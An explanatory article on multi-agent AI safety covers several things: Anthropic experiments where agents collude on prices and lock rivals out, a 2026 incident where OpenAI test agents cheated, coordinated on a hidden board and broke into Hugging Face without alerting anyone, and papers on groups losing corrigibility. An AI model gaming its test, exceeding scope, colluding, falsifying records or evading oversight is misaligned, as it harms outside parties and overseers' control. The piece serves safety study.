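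Suppose ten agents share a queue that picks requests at random. If each sends one request a second, each gets a tenth of the slots. If one agent sends 30 a second while the others still send one, its requests make up 30 of every 39, so it gets 77% of the slots. If all ten send 30 a second, each gets a tenth of the slots again, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10.

The agents would have predicted the flood if they had asked "what if everyone did this?", the question that helped the agents in the fishery. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but warns that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

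### Why copies make the same mistake

Agents that run the same model differ only in what they have read so far and in the software around them. When those match too, the agents often make the same choice, even when the options are practically endless. Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a game, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. They also ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another.

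This similarity turns small risks into large ones, as it did for the robots at the loading platform that decided in groups of five. If 30 copies always act alike and each makes a certain mistake 10% of the time, all 30 make it together 10% of the time.

The agents' similarity should also make them easier to predict. If each of the 18 agents had guessed that the others would choose the same branch name as it did, it would have been right about 17 of the other 29, or 59%. It could then have avoided a clash by adding its own number to the name. Adding the word "new" might not have helped, because the other agents could have added it too. An agent would probably predict the others better by running a few fresh copies of itself than by asking itself what it would do, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe their own behaviour poorly.

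Agents that can predict one another can still reach a bad result. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product at the same cost. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even without one they matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. This was good for the sellers and bad for their customers. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment.

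Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run Anthropic's model, Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Another of these experiments gave three copies of a model the job of rewriting the same Python program, but told each to use a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each of several Claude models, for four hours at a time, and sorted the endings into four kinds:

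- Force: one agent shut the others out of the machine.
- Withdrawal: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way.
- No settlement.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. A more likely explanation was that the others had similar instructions.

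Mythos 5, the newest model in the comparison, reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. Anthropic reports that Mythos agents often shut the others out before making peace, and in some runs a conflict that had ended by force later became a truce. On a company's real server, the fight would have interrupted somebody's work before the truce. A more capable agent can also use force sooner.

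Agents can also reach a truce that their users did not want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed the contest and noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and abandoned the jobs their users had given them. In many other runs that ended well, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in.

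Agents can also avoid such conflicts by sharing less. In the game-building experiment, 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code in 12 hours, and 80 running Opus 4.6 proposed 980. Both groups completed few of their changes, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but only because each agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while sharing much of their work.

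### Foresight, and the judgement to stop

Anthropic suspects that agents need foresight and judgement to settle a conflict themselves. Foresight means considering what the others want, predicting how they will react and using that prediction. Anthropic blames the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to consider the others' goals. Judgement means stopping to ask a person when the situation is unclear. That is hard to combine with getting past obstacles without help, which developers also want because it makes agents useful.

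The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could do so by asking each agent, just before it shuts another out, what the other will do next. If an agent expects retaliation and shuts the other out anyway, it has foresight but lacks the judgement to act on it.

One Mythos Preview agent came close to answering that question unprompted. It considered taking away the others' access, which it called "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. It had foreseen both outcomes, and even with better foresight it would still have had to choose between them.

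Anthropic found a similar gap in its experiments on trust, including the one where agents failed to pass on private facts. Every model understood in the abstract that a source may have its own interests and that agreement is not proof, but the models lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting".

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure hacking. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another.

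Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed signs of one another in a system they shared, and turned part of it into a message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

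Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

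The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the answers that the test required, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, this prediction was wrong and OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

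### Why the agents joined

These models write out their reasoning as they work, so the investigators could look for motives as well as actions. They had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave when joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
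| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software they were meant to test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents therefore expected the attack to help with their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Agents showed the wish to help more clearly in other work on the board, where they volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others something. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to give up its chances, but agreed after other agents urged it to go ahead. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

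Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that many agents knew the attack went beyond their task. One agent noted that breaking into outside systems was out of scope, and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents did not lack information, since the board told them what the group was doing. They recognised that the activity was wrong and took part anyway. (Their reasoning shows less about whether they predicted how much damage the whole group would do.)

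A few agents did hold back. One read about the attack, judged it malicious and stayed out. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen login details. A third asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected had also found the login details for the attack.

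No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. A few posted warnings on the message board instead, where only other agents would read them.

If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was much lower than 1%, or the copies' choices were far from independent. One informer among 1,200 people is enough to stop a plot, but a group of copies, however large, may not contain one.

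The investigation has serious limits. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that took time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators cannot rule out that the agents doing the reading lied. The investigators also did not have time to check the table of motives in detail, and their finding that agents knew they were out of bounds comes from a search of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

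The records were also incomplete. They covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board, and agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The investigators could not question the main model, and their remit did not cover how training led it to behave this way. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that they disclose any removal important to their conclusions. The overall account is fairly reliable because it rests on thousands of messages as well as the transcripts, but the counts of motives are much less reliable.

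### When safe members make an unsafe group

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) takes the attack as evidence that safety often does not carry over from members to groups. A group may lack a safe property that each member has, or gain a dangerous ability that no member has. Anderson adds that when one copy of a model goes wrong, other copies in the same situation are likely to go wrong too, so the model that monitors a group should ideally come from a different family.

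One safe property is corrigibility, the willingness to let a person correct an agent or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents can each have it alone and lose it together. They start from an older puzzle with a single agent, which can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent isn't sure how good its action would be. The person knows, but sometimes chooses badly. If the agent's estimate of the action's value has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the person is, the agent is willing to wait when

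$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent that is unsure of itself waits, because the person knows more. An agent that is confident enough acts, because the person might wrongly stop it. (If it is confident that the action is bad, it switches itself off.)

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48. With $\sigma=\beta=1$ the limit is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each cell in the table shows what agent 1 expects, then what agent 2 does.

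| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected result slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41, by launching. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Once both have launched, neither can do better by going back to waiting, and the manager has no say. Both agents now have lower expected results than when both were waiting.

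Each agent acts because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. If campaign 2, worth $u_2$, will run anyway, then launching campaign 1, worth $u_1$, changes the result by

$$0.4u_1+0.6u_2-u_2=0.4(u_1-u_2)$$

Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384. The variance is only 0.32, which lowers the limit for waiting from 0.5 to 0.16, so agent 1 no longer waits. Better foresight does not help here, because each agent launches exactly when it correctly predicts that the other will.

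Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility does carry over when the values of the actions add up, as they might if each campaign had its own budget and customers. Whether waiting is worthwhile then doesn't depend on the other agent's choice. They call this case an exception and report that the failure appears with many other ways of combining the values. Their agents choose at the same time, cannot talk and never change their beliefs, so the result shows that the failure is possible but doesn't establish how common it is. The failure in the example also depends on the agents disagreeing strongly. If their estimates were 0.25 and −0.25, by the same formula, agent 2 would rather wait even if agent 1 launched.

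### Were these agents already unsafe?

The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for Anderson's argument than it looks, because its agents already behaved badly as individuals. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one case, an agent was rewarded for copying an answer it was not supposed to see. Agents had also learned to leave notes for one another in places not meant for messages. Anderson accepts that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined it.

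A check on each agent alone could therefore have caught much of the attack, which in that respect was not an emergent hazard. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

The group still seems to have made things worse. OpenAI names messages from peers as one of three causes, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone, but they caution that this is hard to know without further experiments. To measure the group's effect, researchers would have to give the same model the same impossible tasks, without any way for it to find other agents, and count how often it attacked an outside company.

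Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 ordinary office tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies, such as a bank that had made its profits through discriminatory lending. The teams produced better business plans but adhered less closely to the rules of conduct their developer had trained them on. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team for conduct on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused the job more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals.

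Agents in the teams concentrated on their own part of the job and overlooked the wider rules. When one refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it. The agent that stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face had just as little effect on its group. An agent that acts on its forecast may avoid contributing to the harm, but to prevent it, the agent has to persuade the others or tell someone who can stop them.

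Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and good conduct conflict, and they do not claim that every model shows the gap. An AI model did most of the scoring, but people who rated 74 of the proposals found the same difference. This evidence is still more useful here than the incident, because both conditions used the same model and it had not set out to cheat.

Better training of individual agents would help, but developers can't just make them more or less willing to follow others. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to their peers. Anthropic tried training Claude to resist hostile agents, and in a simulated business Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals.

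Clearer instructions may be a quicker remedy. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In early results, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This suggests that models can often stay within bounds when reminded to. However, the test measures a model's own tendency to break in, and 1,200 agents sharing a message board would also be reminding one another that their peers were breaking in.
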